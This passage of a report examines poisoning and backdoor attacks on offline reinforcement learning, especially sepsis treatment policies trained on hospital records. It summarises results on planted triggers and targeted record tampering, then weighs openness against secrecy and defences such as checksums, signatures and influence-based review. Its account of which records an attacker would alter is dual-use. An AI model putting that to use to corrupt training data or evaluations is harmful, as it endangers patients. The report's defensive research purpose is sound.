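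The experiments covered three simulated robots, a driving simulator and four algorithms. With α at 1% and ε at 5% of the largest value in the record, policies lost 83% of their score on average. The loss rose to 90% when the attacker grouped records by features that a neural network had learned from the clean data. In the driving task alone, the corresponding losses were 68% and 85%. When the attacker had access to only 1% of the data for the walking robot, a policy learned with Conservative Q-Learning lost 70% of its score.

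These losses are much larger than those in Xu and colleagues' tests, even though the attack altered far fewer records. One likely reason is that false rewards leave good behaviour in the data, where a pessimistic algorithm can still find it, while this attack removes examples of rare behaviour. A comparable rare case in intensive care might be a patient with septic shock who suddenly starts to bleed and needs different treatment. It is unknown whether removing a few such examples would damage a sepsis policy as badly.

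In work from December 2025, Qiu and colleagues tested an attack that makes the largest changes to the records with the largest temporal-difference errors. They compared it with less selective attacks on the walking robot. A policy learned from clean data with Conservative Q-Learning scored 3,718. At the most damaging setting, the score fell to 3,152 after random noise in random records, 2,129 after harmful changes to random records, and 681 after the full attack. In 27 of 28 comparisons, the full attack did more damage than a version that made equal-sized changes to high-error records.

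The loss in score varied widely by algorithm. Across seven settings of the attack, Conservative Q-Learning lost 28% to 82% of its clean-data score, and BCQ and BEAR had similar ranges. Implicit Q-Learning lost only 14% to 33%. It had the lowest score on clean data, 1,779, but the highest after the strongest attack, 1,197.

In sepsis, the records with the largest errors would probably include unexpected deaths and unexpected recoveries, since survival is usually the only reward. If the robot results carry over to patient data, changing those outcomes would affect a policy more than changing predictable ones, but nobody has tested this.

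### Backdoors in offline data

In 2022, Wu and colleagues described poisoning an offline dataset without knowing the learning algorithm as an open problem. Later that year, Gong and colleagues presented BAFFLE, a method that plants a backdoor without that knowledge. They altered 10% of the records in datasets for three simulated robots and one simulated driving task, each containing 100,000 to 2 million transitions. The altered records paired the backdoor's trigger with a harmful action and a high reward. They then trained policies on the data with nine algorithms, and none was immune.

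Without the trigger, the policies' scores fell by 3.4% on average, so ordinary testing would give little warning. When the trigger appeared for 20 consecutive steps, scores fell by an average of 63%, 54% and 65% for the three robots and 47% for the car. A sepsis trajectory has at most 18 steps, so a 20-step trigger would not fit in one. Shorter triggers also worked, though usually less well.

Pessimism gave only partial protection. For the hopping robot, the policy learned with Conservative Q-Learning, a pessimistic method, lost 48% of its score under the 20-step trigger, while the policy learned by behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded actions and ignores rewards, lost 86%. So a policy that only imitates clinicians is not necessarily safer, because it would imitate the false records too.

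Gong and colleagues also trained the poisoned policies further on clean data, but this barely weakened the backdoor. Scores with the trigger present rose by at most 8.1%, and for one robot they fell by 0.9%. A hospital therefore could not assume that further training on its own accurate records would remove a backdoor from a shared policy.

*CS-GBA*, from January 2026, planted backdoors by altering 5% of the records for the same three robots. In the walking task, a policy trained with Conservative Q-Learning scored 3,430 without the trigger and 452 when the trigger appeared every ten steps. When the attackers chose the same number of records at random, the policy still scored 2,972 with the trigger, so the damage depended heavily on which records were altered.

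The difference between altering chosen records and altering random ones depends heavily on how often the trigger appears. When it appeared every 20 steps instead of every ten, the policy scored 3,166 with chosen records and 3,290 with random ones, and neither backdoor did much harm. Altering 10% of the records made the backdoor stronger but also lowered the policy's normal score to 2,382, a drop that an ordinary test might reveal.

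The *CS-GBA* results also show that an algorithm can resist one attack and fail against another. Implicit Q-learning best resisted the attack by Qiu and colleagues, but in *CS-GBA* its score in the walking task fell from 1,429 to 141 when the trigger appeared every ten steps.

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues found that a later request to delete some data can strengthen a largely dormant backdoor. Such requests increased the loss caused by the trigger by an average of 23 percentage points across six pairings of a simulated robot and an algorithm.

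### When reward poisoning fails

Most of this research shows that a particular attack works. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) instead gives an exact condition for when an attacker can impose a chosen policy with little tampering and when this is impossible. The proof covers linear decision problems, in which the reward and the probability of moving to each next state are weighted sums of features of the current state and action.

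A simple case shows why an attack can fail. Suppose an algorithm assumes that

reward = c + w × dose.

An attacker can change the recorded rewards to make w positive, so that the highest dose looks best, or negative, so that the lowest dose looks best. No values of c and w make a middle dose look best, because the estimated reward is a straight line, which is highest at one end. If the algorithm estimated a separate reward for each dose, the attacker could make a middle dose look best.

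The general test searches for false rewards that fit the algorithm's linear form, leave the rewards for the target policy's actions unchanged, and make every alternative look worse by the largest possible gap. If that gap is above zero, the total tampering the attacker needs grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average per episode shrinks towards zero. If the gap is zero or less, the total grows at least in proportion to the number of episodes, even against a standard algorithm with no special defences.

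Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues checked the condition on three simulated control tasks, after using a neural network to find features that made each task approximately linear. Attacks succeeded in 97–100% of the cases the test classed as vulnerable and failed in 88–95% of those it classed as robust. The same task could fall into either class because the network found different features each time. This suggests that a treatment policy's vulnerability depends on how researchers describe the patient as well as on the records.

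However, their attacker works online, altering rewards while the algorithm acts and gathers data. A hospital database is fixed before training starts, so it has no direct equivalent to a total amount of tampering that grows with every new episode. The bounds on rewards and the fixed features would also limit an attack on a fixed dataset, but the proof does not show how much tampering such an attack would need.

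### Has anyone poisoned a policy learned from real patients?

No published study appears to have altered real patient trajectories and measured how the learned treatment policy changed. Anyone who can read MIMIC-IV can change a private copy and train a policy on it, but measuring the harm is more difficult. Researchers could count how many recommended doses had changed, but they could not determine how many more patients would die as a result.

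The closest experiments on health records tested attacks on other kinds of model. *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks* (2021) describes planting a backdoor in models that predict whether a patient will die, and reports that an attacker could fully control the predictions. This shows that records of vital signs and laboratory values can carry a backdoor. But those models learn from a fixed label for each patient, whereas a treatment policy also depends on estimates passed back from later states.

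*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* used 65,000 clinical notes about breast cancer from the Mayo Clinic, but it targeted a language model. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) attacked a reinforcement learning system, but by changing the answers the system received in use, not its training data. Abtahi and colleagues analyze poisoning scenarios rather than test them in experiments. In one scenario, false feedback biases a system that schedules operating rooms.

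### Why patient records may behave differently

The simulated robots earn a reward at almost every step, while a sepsis trajectory usually has a single reward at the end, so changing one death to a survival alters the return of up to 18 treatment decisions. But the false survival credits all of those decisions. If a patient received dose B once and dose A several times, both doses look better. The dose example avoids this problem by giving each patient only one treatment.

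The effect also weakens as it passes back to earlier decisions. Suppose 20 patients share the same last state and treatment. Falsely recording one of them as having survived changes that patient's reward by 30 points and raises the group's average by 1.5. If one in ten patients given an earlier treatment later reach that state and treatment, the earlier treatment's estimated value rises by only about 0.15. To change decisions early in a stay, an attacker would need many more false outcomes than the dose example suggests.

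Unlike the simulators' data, patient records omit some of what influences treatment. *Reinforcement Learning in Neurocritical and Neurosurgical Care* gives surgeons' preferences as an example of such an influence, and *The Health Gym* warns that a policy may be unsafe if the data omit variables that influenced treatment. This confounding could also make tampering easier. If it makes a harmful treatment look almost as good as the best one, an attacker needs to shift the estimated outcomes only slightly to make the harmful treatment look better.

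*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes a problem it calls the palliative confounder. Staff may withdraw treatment from a dying patient for good reasons, but an algorithm trained only on readings and doses can learn that withdrawal is the right response to those readings. Researchers can exclude such patients if the record shows that care had become palliative. Removing that entry could therefore change the learned policy even if every dose, laboratory value and recorded death stayed the same.

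A more pessimistic algorithm, which penalizes rare treatments more heavily, would make those treatments harder for an attacker to promote. But it could also fail to recommend them to the patients who need them, a drawback that pessimism does not have for a robot. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) points out that a rarely given treatment is not necessarily unsafe. Some are rare because few patients need them.

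Sepsis policies are also unstable without tampering. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* found that they can change significantly with the input features, the length of the time steps, the reward and even the random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* notes that offline algorithms are sensitive to their settings and often produce policies that do well in development but fail in use. This instability means that an attacker could not be sure that changes designed for one version of an analysis would work on another, and researchers could easily mistake the effect of altered records for ordinary variation between training runs.

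As in the DOPE experiments, random noise harmed the walking robot's policy far less than a deliberate attack did, but hospital errors are not always random. A badly calibrated monitor can shift every reading in the same direction. If one ward uses that monitor and a particular dose more than other wards do, the error could make the dose look better or worse than it is, much as a deliberate attack would.

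## Does opening models and data to public vetting make tampering easier?

The most damaging attacks on evaluation require the attacker to know how researchers will evaluate. Medical researchers publish much of this information so that others can check their work. Whether publishing it helps an attacker depends on what researchers publish, when they publish it, and whether anyone can still change the data afterwards. The evidence about attacks comes mainly from simulated patients, robots and games, so applying it to hospital records is an inference. The evidence about outside checks comes from real hospitals, but it concerns honest mistakes rather than tampering.

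### The argument from public vetting

Lobo and colleagues justify the white-box attacker in their DOPE experiments on the grounds that healthcare researchers normally benchmark models and often release them so that others can vet them before use. To check a treatment policy, independent reviewers need the policy itself and the details of its evaluation, but making these public also makes them available to attackers.

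The argument that openness makes tampering easier is a good reason to test estimators against a well-informed attacker. It is weaker as a description of a likely attack, partly because a research group normally publishes a policy after evaluating it, when tampering can no longer change the published estimate. The attacker can affect only later evaluations, and only if those evaluations use data the attacker can still alter.

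Public vetting helps an attacker most when a hospital evaluates a published policy on records the attacker can change. Suppose a group publishes a sepsis policy that it evaluated on MIMIC-IV version 3.1. An attacker who downloads the policy is too late to influence that result, but a hospital may evaluate the policy on its own records before adopting it. A data analyst there who can change those records and knows the hospital's evaluation method has everything the DOPE attack requires.

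### What do the data, the code and the policy each reveal?

From the data alone, an attacker can estimate how likely clinicians were to choose each treatment, which is the denominator of each importance weight. The attacker can also see which treatments are rare and therefore easy to promote, but not which policy someone will evaluate or on which patients.

The evaluation code shows how a group selects patients, defines states and rewards, and estimates a policy's value. If it includes the random seed, it also determines which patients go into the test set. Someone who has the code but not the data can tell what kind of record affects the evaluation, but not which patients have such records.

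The trained policy supplies the numerator of the importance weight. An attacker who also has the data and code can calculate every patient's weight and find the few patients who dominate the estimate.

Keeping only the policy secret achieves little, because anyone with the data and code can train a similar one. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) studies poisoning of systems that learn to flag unusual activity. It assumes that attackers know the algorithm and that the training data and the learned model are harder to get, though attackers can approximate the model by collecting similar data. In medicine, a copy might be less exact, since policies for treating sepsis can change with the random seed used in training.

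### The case for openness

When many researchers hold copies of a dataset, later changes to the official version become easier to detect. Johnson and colleagues list the eight tables that changed between versions 3.0 and 3.1 of MIMIC-IV, and the tables containing charted vital signs, intravenous drugs and dates of death are not among them. Anyone who kept version 3.0 can compare those tables with the new ones, which would reveal even a single, plausible change to a date of death.

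These copies do not protect against changes made before the first release, because every copy would contain the same false value. To detect later changes, someone has to compare the copies. But users do find faults, as they did with the laboratory codes in version 3.0, and they need access to the database to do so.

Openness also lets outsiders test defences. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write that other researchers quickly showed that most proposed defences against inputs designed to fool a model had been tested incorrectly or incompletely. A team that has worked hard on a defence can easily convince itself that the defence works. They add that a system that withstands an attacker with full knowledge can also withstand one who knows less, but not necessarily the reverse.

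Hiding the learning algorithm would probably do little to stop attacks on policy learning, since attackers in several black-box studies damaged policies for simulated robots without knowing the algorithm. Those attackers still had access to training data, usually all of it, so the studies provide little evidence about the effect of restricting the data.

### What did a closed sepsis model cost?

The Epic Sepsis Model shows what can happen when outsiders cannot easily check a medical model. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of hospital record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 but does not recommend treatment. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, which is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5.

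In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations and found an AUC of 0.63. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations, according to Contagion's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in other outside evaluations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

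Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Singh thought this definition was not the clinically useful one, but did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. Epic replied that the Michigan definition was too broad and produced more false alarms, and that the model had flagged 183 patients whom clinicians might have missed.

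Singh told Contagion that hospitals could not know how far to trust Epic's confidential information sheet, because the developer alone decided what to test and report. The same secrecy could have hidden a falsified evaluation. But a closed model can still work as well as its developer claims, as Singh's team found when it evaluated another Epic model, the Deterioration Index.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. The new version's results were broadly in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had given the researchers in a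 video meeting. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version, but more than 100 still used the old one.

The Michigan team could test the first version of Epic's sepsis model without its code because the hospital already had the model's scores for its patients and knew who had developed sepsis. Treatment policies are harder to check this way because a hospital never learns how its patients would have fared with other treatments. Off-policy evaluation also requires the policy's choices for each patient and its definitions of state and reward, so secrecy would hinder checks of a treatment policy more than it hindered checks of Epic's alerts.

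Hospitals in the United States are about to lose some of the information they receive about predictive tools. Since January 2025, certified record software has had to give users 31 facts about such tools, including the data they learned from and how the developer validated them, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared these disclosures to a nutrition label. A federal rule finalised in October 2026 ends the requirement, with the stated aim of reducing the burden on developers. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports savings of $1.55 billion from the rule as a whole. Its provisions take effect around the end of the year, according to the text of the rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026).

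These disclosures would have been useful after a tampering incident. If someone discovered false records in a shared database, a hospital could check whether its sepsis tool was trained on that database. An attacker would gain little from the disclosures, since they include neither the patient records nor the code.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning and consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence's algorithm will stay secret. Designers can follow the principle by assuming that an attacker knows the algorithm, without having to publish everything themselves.

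The cryptographic argument for openness fits shared patient data badly because ciphers are designed to withstand an enemy who knows the method, while the estimators that the DOPE attack targeted have no such protection. Publishing the details of a weak estimator may lead someone to improve it, but an attacker can use the same details in the meantime.

A shared dataset also has no obvious equivalent to a cipher's key, which keeps outsiders from reading a message. Researchers are supposed to read the data, and the danger is that someone will change it. According to *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018), defenders who cannot verify the integrity of their training or test data may be vulnerable to poisoning.

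The nearest equivalent to a key is the password or other credential that lets maintainers write to the database. Carlini and colleagues require that a legitimate secret be easy for the defender to replace and impossible for an attacker to extract by using the system. A well-managed password meets both conditions. The comparison is imperfect, though, because changing a stolen password stops further tampering but does not repair the records already altered.

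### The case for restraint

Knowing which patients affect an evaluation's result can greatly reduce the number of records an attacker has to change. The MIMIC-III evaluation by Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues rested on about 25 of 3,855 test patients. If those 25 had equal weights, changing three of their outcomes from death to survival would raise the estimated survival rate by 12 percentage points. An attacker who did not know which patients counted would have to change about 463 outcomes at random to reach three of the 25 on average.

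An attacker with the data, code and policy can also test changes in advance by altering a private copy, running the evaluation and adjusting the changes until the estimate looks believable. If the researchers have published their checks for suspicious records, the attacker can run those too. DOPE's results suggest that knowing the data, code and policy matters, since random changes of the same size as the targeted ones caused little error in the simulations.

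Errors in a popular dataset can also affect every study that uses it, so two groups that reach the same conclusion from it may only be repeating those errors. If everyone also used the same test patients and estimator, an attacker could target them all with one set of changes.

Research groups currently select patients and evaluate policies too differently for a single attack to work well across many studies. An attacker can affect many studies slightly or target one, but would struggle to do both.

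Keeping methods secret seems to do more harm than good, because it makes honest checking harder and still leaves registered users and insiders with much of what they need to tamper with the data. It makes more sense to conceal which patients a future evaluation will use, at least until nobody can change their records.

### Which middle courses would help?

Researchers can limit what an attacker learns, or what one attacker can change, without making all models and data private. The table's entries are inferences from how each measure works, since nobody appears to have tested these measures against tampering with patient records.

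| Measure | Whom it would hinder | Whom it would not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Open code, with data and models for registered users only | outsiders who want to rehearse an attack anonymously | registered users, or staff who alter records before release |
| Withheld test patients | someone who alters only the public copy | hospital staff who falsify records before the split, or the maintainers |
| Evaluation at a second hospital | someone who can write to only one hospital's data | someone with access to both, or a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the second hospital's data |
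| Analysis plan fixed in advance | an analyst who would choose the most flattering method afterwards | anyone who alters the data |

Under the MIMIC-IV licence, PhysioNet users agree to put the code behind their publications in a repository open to the research community and not to share access to the data. In April 2024, the MIMIC-IV team issued guidelines that apply the same sharing rule to models as to derived datasets, because either may contain sensitive information.

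This arrangement exists mainly to protect privacy, but it also requires anyone who wants the real data or a shared policy to register first. That might deter a casual attacker, but a determined one could complete the course and sign the agreement, or steal a login, and then use the public code to train a copy of a policy its developers never released.

#### Withheld patients

Johnson and colleagues removed 15,748 patients, about 5% of the total, from version 2.1 of MIMIC-IV in November 2022 to keep as an internal test set. Two months later, in version 2.2, they changed which patients they withheld. The release notes list the same numbers of removed patients, admissions and intensive-care stays for both versions, so it is unclear how much the selection changed.

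These patients are not a good secret by Carlini and colleagues' standard. The row counts show that they were already in version 2.0, released in June 2022. Anyone who kept that version can identify the patients missing from version 2.2 and read their records. If the maintainers withheld a different group, people could look up those patients in older copies too. Patients who had never appeared in a release would make a better test set.

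Read access to the withheld records does not let anyone change the maintainers' copy. A dishonest developer could train a policy on those records to inflate its score. But if an attacker altered only the public data, a policy trained on them would still be tested on unaltered records. This protection fails if the false entries were made before the data were split.

The withheld group, with 3,762 intensive-care stays, is also small for off-policy evaluation. If sepsis were as common among them as in *The Mechanism Matters*, about 670 would qualify. If the share of those with a weight above zero were the same as in the MIMIC-III test, the estimate would depend on about four patients.

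#### A second hospital

A policy trained on altered records from a Boston hospital may do worse when researchers evaluate it on unaltered records from another hospital. They would then have reason to doubt the policy, even if they never found the false records. This check works best if the two hospitals' data are managed separately. MIMIC-IV and eICU record care at different hospitals, but PhysioNet distributes both datasets, so someone with sufficient access to the repository could alter both.

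Hospitals also differ for ordinary reasons, so a poor result is hard to interpret. In the Wong and colleagues study, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases with the second version of the Epic model, while another needed 37. A modest difference between hospitals would therefore be weak evidence of tampering, and tampering that had only a modest effect could be mistaken for normal variation.

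The four health systems analysed their data separately and shared no patient records, so a false record in one system's test data could not affect another's results. But each system had first adjusted the model using data from its own past patients. Local adjustment can make a model more accurate, but it also means that someone with write access to local records could influence both the model and its evaluation.

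#### A plan fixed in advance

Committing to an analysis plan in advance prevents dishonest or overly hopeful analysts from trying several sets of choices on accurate data and reporting only the best result. These choices can change the conclusion. The OVISS mortality result, for example, lost statistical significance with two-hour time steps or equal reward weights.

A published plan can also help an attacker by revealing the estimator and test patients before the evaluation. Researchers could reduce this risk by making a fixed copy of the data before publishing the plan and choosing the test patients at random only afterward. Carlini and colleagues accept fresh randomness as a legitimate secret, because an attacker can know how the draw works and still be unable to predict its result.

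Drawing the test set late would make an attack harder but would not prevent it. If the policy were already public, an attacker could still work out which patients in the whole database would have a weight above zero. If researchers then drew one patient in five for the test, the attacker would have to alter 15 of those patients' records, instead of three, to expect three in the test set.

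## Which checks can catch tampering before the data are used?

A computer can check almost perfectly whether a copy of a dataset matches the official release. Checking whether the release itself is accurate is much harder, because it requires the hospital's original records or a clinician who notices something odd. Researchers have tested automatic methods for finding altered records mainly on simulated patients, so we can only infer how well they would work on hospital data.

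### How a checksum works

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short checksum. SHA-256, the function PhysioNet uses, produces a checksum of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same checksum, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. If someone changed the blood pressure of the 67-year-old woman with septic shock from 66 to 56 in the finished table, the table's checksum would change. To hide the edit, the attacker would need a false table with the original checksum, and finding one by trial and error would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts.

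The check has four steps:

1. The maintainers compute a checksum for every file in the release and list them in a file called SHA256SUMS.txt.
2. A researcher downloads the data and the list.
3. The researcher's computer calculates the checksums again from the downloaded files.
4. A standard command compares the two sets and reports any file that differs or is missing.

*MIMIC-IV Clinical Database Demo* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) provides such a list with an open sample of 100 patients. The list is 2.9 kilobytes, and the data are 15.5 megabytes. The list for PhysioNet's *MIMIC-IV-ECG*, a collection of heart recordings, is 176 megabytes because each recording has its own files. ECGBench's *MIMIC-IV-ECG* used that list as an inventory to confirm that the collection has exactly 800,035 recordings.

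In the heart collection, a checksum mismatch identifies a single recording. MIMIC-IV's main tables each hold data on many patients, so a mismatch there would show which table had changed but not which row. The standard command ignores files that are not on the checksum list, so a researcher who wants to rule out added files also has to compare the file names.

If every checksum matches, the researcher's copy is identical to the files the maintainers used to compute the checksums. Checksums can't detect changes made before then. If a nurse charted a false 56 at the bedside, or someone altered the value during extraction, the maintainers would compute the checksum from a table that already contained the false value, and every copy would pass.

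### Why a checksum should not be kept only beside the data

PhysioNet stores its list of checksums in the same place as the files it covers. The list can reveal a damaged download, but not tampering by an attacker who controls the repository, because someone who can replace both a file and its checksum can make them match (Transloadit, *Download files with cURL and verify SHA-256 checksums*). In February 2016, attackers broke into the official website of Linux Mint, a free operating system, and many people downloaded a compromised installer before anyone discovered it, according to DigitalOcean's *How to Verify Downloaded Files* (2018).

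A digital signature makes this kind of replacement much harder. The maintainers create two matching keys, keep one private and publish the other. They compute a checksum of SHA256SUMS.txt and use the private key to turn it into a signature, which protects the entire release because the list covers every file. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the list, but only someone with the private key can sign a new list.

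If the maintainers signed the list of checksums with a private key, an intruder could replace the data and the list but could not produce a valid signature, unless the key was stored on the same server as the data. Researchers would also need to get the public key from somewhere the intruder did not control. A dishonest maintainer with the private key could still sign false data, though the signature would show whose key was used. The MIMIC-IV demo comes with checksums but no signature file.

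Researchers could get much of the same protection without waiting for PhysioNet. If each group printed the 64-character checksum of SHA256SUMS.txt in its paper, readers could check that their copy of the whole release matched the one the group used. Someone who later altered the repository could not also alter the journals. This would protect only against changes made after the first such paper.

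### What security agencies recommend

NSA's *AI Data Security* (May 2025), joint guidance from US, Australian, New Zealand and UK security agencies, recommends that data providers sign the original version of a dataset and that whoever revises it sign the revision. It also recommends a signed, append-only ledger of changes, in which people can add entries but not rewrite old ones. Users should check the database's certificate each time they train a model on the database. If the check fails, they should stop training and audit the whole database.

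A hospital that kept such a ledger would retain the original reading of 66 and the later 56, with the signature of the person who changed it. Outside users of MIMIC-IV see only the final value, because Johnson and colleagues removed the audit trails. The ledger would not catch a false reading typed at the bedside, because it would record that reading as a properly signed original.

Much of the guidance concerns data gathered from the web, and one of its rules of thumb would mislead users of hospital data. The NSA suggests that gradual changes in a model's inputs or performance usually reflect natural drift, while abrupt ones are more likely to indicate an attack. But recorded deaths among intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV nearly tripled in one release because of a legitimate improvement in the records. An attacker working slowly could also keep every change small.

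The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and agencies from seven other countries issued broader guidance in March 2026, covering data, models, software and hardware. In its section on data, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* says that hashes and signatures verify data only against the source, so they miss anything altered before publication. Methods for tracking every change since a dataset's creation are still in development. The agencies also advise keeping outside data on an isolated system until it has passed tests, and they say prevention is often more effective than detection. Prevention suits shared patient data because one false but plausible number is very hard to find afterwards.

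### Provenance reports and fixed versions

Researchers who use a dataset can at least report where it came from. Under the TRIPOD+AI checklist, they should report the source of the data, the dates of collection, the number and location of the centres, and the criteria for including patients. They should also report how they prepared the data, checked data quality and handled missing values, and whether others can obtain the data and code.

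The checklist's questions identify datasets with no known history, such as the two Kaggle tables that scored zero. They would not reveal tampering in MIMIC-IV, because an honest author could answer every question correctly while using altered records. The checklist also doesn't cover policies that choose treatments, only models that predict outcomes, and a study can satisfy it without giving a checksum.

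Version pinning means recording exactly which release a study used and returning to that release whenever someone repeats the analysis. For MIMIC-IV on Google's cloud service, this means using the versioned dataset name, although researchers still rely on the maintainers to keep the contents under that name unchanged. A researcher who also exports the selected patients' records and stores a checksum of that file can later check whether those records have changed.

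Pinning a study to one version of the dataset protects it from later tampering, but the study also misses later corrections. A group that pinned version 3.0 would have kept that version's faulty laboratory codes. The safest course is to rerun the analysis on each new release and investigate any large change in the result.

Johnson and colleagues publish the expected number of rows in each table in the separate MIMIC Code Repository, so someone who added or deleted patients would have to change the counts there too to avoid detection. A database can also require that every patient in the data tables appear in the master list. Two patients in version 3.0 broke this rule, and so would a fake patient who was not added to the list. Neither check would detect a death changed to a survival.

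### Comparison with the hospital's records or another database

Only the hospital can check a release directly against the original records, but it would not have to check every stay. Suppose an attacker had altered 1% of a cohort of 20,000 stays. If staff compared 300 randomly chosen stays with the hospital's charts, they would have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered stay. If the attacker had altered 5%, staff would need to compare only about 60 stays for the same chance.

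Random checks work badly against an attacker who knows which patients matter, because that attacker may need to alter only a few stays. If only three had been altered, a sample of 300 would have about a 4% chance of including any of them. Comparing the data with the hospital's chart would also miss entries that were already false in the chart. Staff would need a separate record of the same event to catch those, such as the monitor's log or the pharmacy's record of the drugs it supplied.

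Outside researchers can compare MIMIC-IV with another database, such as eICU, to see whether patients with similar readings and treatments have similar outcomes. This could reveal a large distortion in a common treatment, but it is easier to make a rare treatment look better, and harder to detect. In the earlier example, five false survivals raised the number of survivors on dose B from 12 out of 20 patients to 17. If the second database also had 20 such patients and 12 had survived, a standard test of the difference would give a p-value of about 0.08. Most researchers would attribute that difference to chance, even before allowing for real differences between hospitals.

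### Why most alarms are false

Statistical screening looks for altered records without needing the originals for comparison. The NSA recommends running anomaly detectors before training and removing the suspicious records they find. How well this works depends on the detector and on how rare tampering is.

Take a dataset of 20,000 records, 5% of them altered, and a detector that catches 47% of altered records and wrongly flags 16% of the others. Lobo and colleagues measured those rates for Isolation Forest on simulated HIV patients. The detector finds 470 of the 1,000 altered records but also flags 3,040 of the 19,000 genuine ones. Of its 3,510 alarms, about one in seven is right, and 530 altered records remain in the data. In general, if t is the share of altered records that a detector catches and f the share of genuine records it flags, then

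share of alarms that are right = αt / (αt + (1 − α)f).

The next table applies the same detector to smaller attacks.

| Fraction altered (α) | Altered records | Alarms | Correct alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 3,510 | 470 | 13% |
| 1% | 200 | 3,262 | 94 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 3,206 | 9 | 0.3% |
| none | 0 | 3,200 | 0 | 0% |

The number of alarms barely changes, so a researcher could not use it to determine whether anyone had attacked the data. At ten minutes a record, one person would need almost 15 weeks of full-time work to review 3,510 alarms. For half the alarms to be correct while the detector still catches 47% of the tampering, it could wrongly flag at most about 2.5% of genuine records if 5% of all records are altered, or about 0.5% if 1% are.

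Checks based on physiology could produce far fewer false alarms. Mean arterial pressure is roughly a third of the way from diastolic (lower) to systolic (upper) pressure. If the woman's chart shows 90 over 54, her mean should be about 66, so a recorded mean of 56 does not fit. Abtahi and colleagues make a similar case for models with built-in constraints. Their example is a program for orthodontists that reduces video of a smile to 13 facial landmarks and eight measurements, so poisoning might be detectable if the model produces an anatomically impossible face. An attacker who knew the blood pressure rule could evade that check by changing all three numbers together.

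A search for near-duplicates, which the NSA recommends for other reasons, might catch an attacker who added fake survivors by copying real patients' records and changing a few values. The search would not detect a changed outcome in an existing record, because that change creates no duplicate.

### Using influence scores to choose what to check

A reviewer can check the records that most affect the result, rather than those that look odd. In 2020, Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues proposed this for off-policy evaluation. Their method calculates how much removing each observation would change a policy's estimated value. Clinicians then judge whether the most influential observations are believable. The researchers tried the method on medical simulations and real intensive-care data. They designed it to find weaknesses in the evaluation, such as noise and sparse data, and did not test it against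 an attacker.

The three-patient example shows why this check might work. Before tampering, the surviving patient had a weight of 2 and the estimated survival rate was 0.50. Tampering raised her weight to 20 and the estimate to 0.91. Removing her would reduce the estimate to zero either before or after tampering, but removing either of the other patients after tampering would change it by only about 0.04. After tampering, the false record is the most influential, so a clinician would see it first. If it showed a blood pressure of 88 instead of 58, the clinician might ask why the staff had started norepinephrine.

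The review could also take little work. In the MIMIC-III evaluation that depended on about 25 patients, a clinician could read all their records in a day. Dependence on a few patients helps an attacker, but it also lets a reviewer identify which records to check.

But the method would miss several kinds of attack:

- **False records that support one another.** With five false survivals, dose B has 17 survivors out of 20, or 85%. Removing one of the false survivors leaves 16 out of 19, or 84%, so no single record looks important. Only removing all five brings the rate down to 80%, level with dose A.
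- **Records that tampering has made unimportant.** If an attacker changes a dying patient's recorded treatment to one the evaluation policy would never choose, the patient's weight falls to zero and the record drops off the reviewer's list.
- **Deleted records**, which leave nothing to review.
- **Changes spread thinly over many patients.** If all records have similar influence, as may have been true in the cancer and HIV simulations, a ranking would give a reviewer little guidance.

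The reviewer also has to recognise a false record from the data alone. A death changed to a survival may look ordinary, and an outside clinician with de-identified data cannot look up the original chart. The hospital could, so influence scores may be most useful for choosing which stays its staff compare with their own records. Computing time is a practical obstacle. Lobo and colleagues report that it grows with the square of the number of parameters in a nonlinear model, so doubling the size of a neural network would roughly quadruple the time.

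### Combining hashes with weighted imitation

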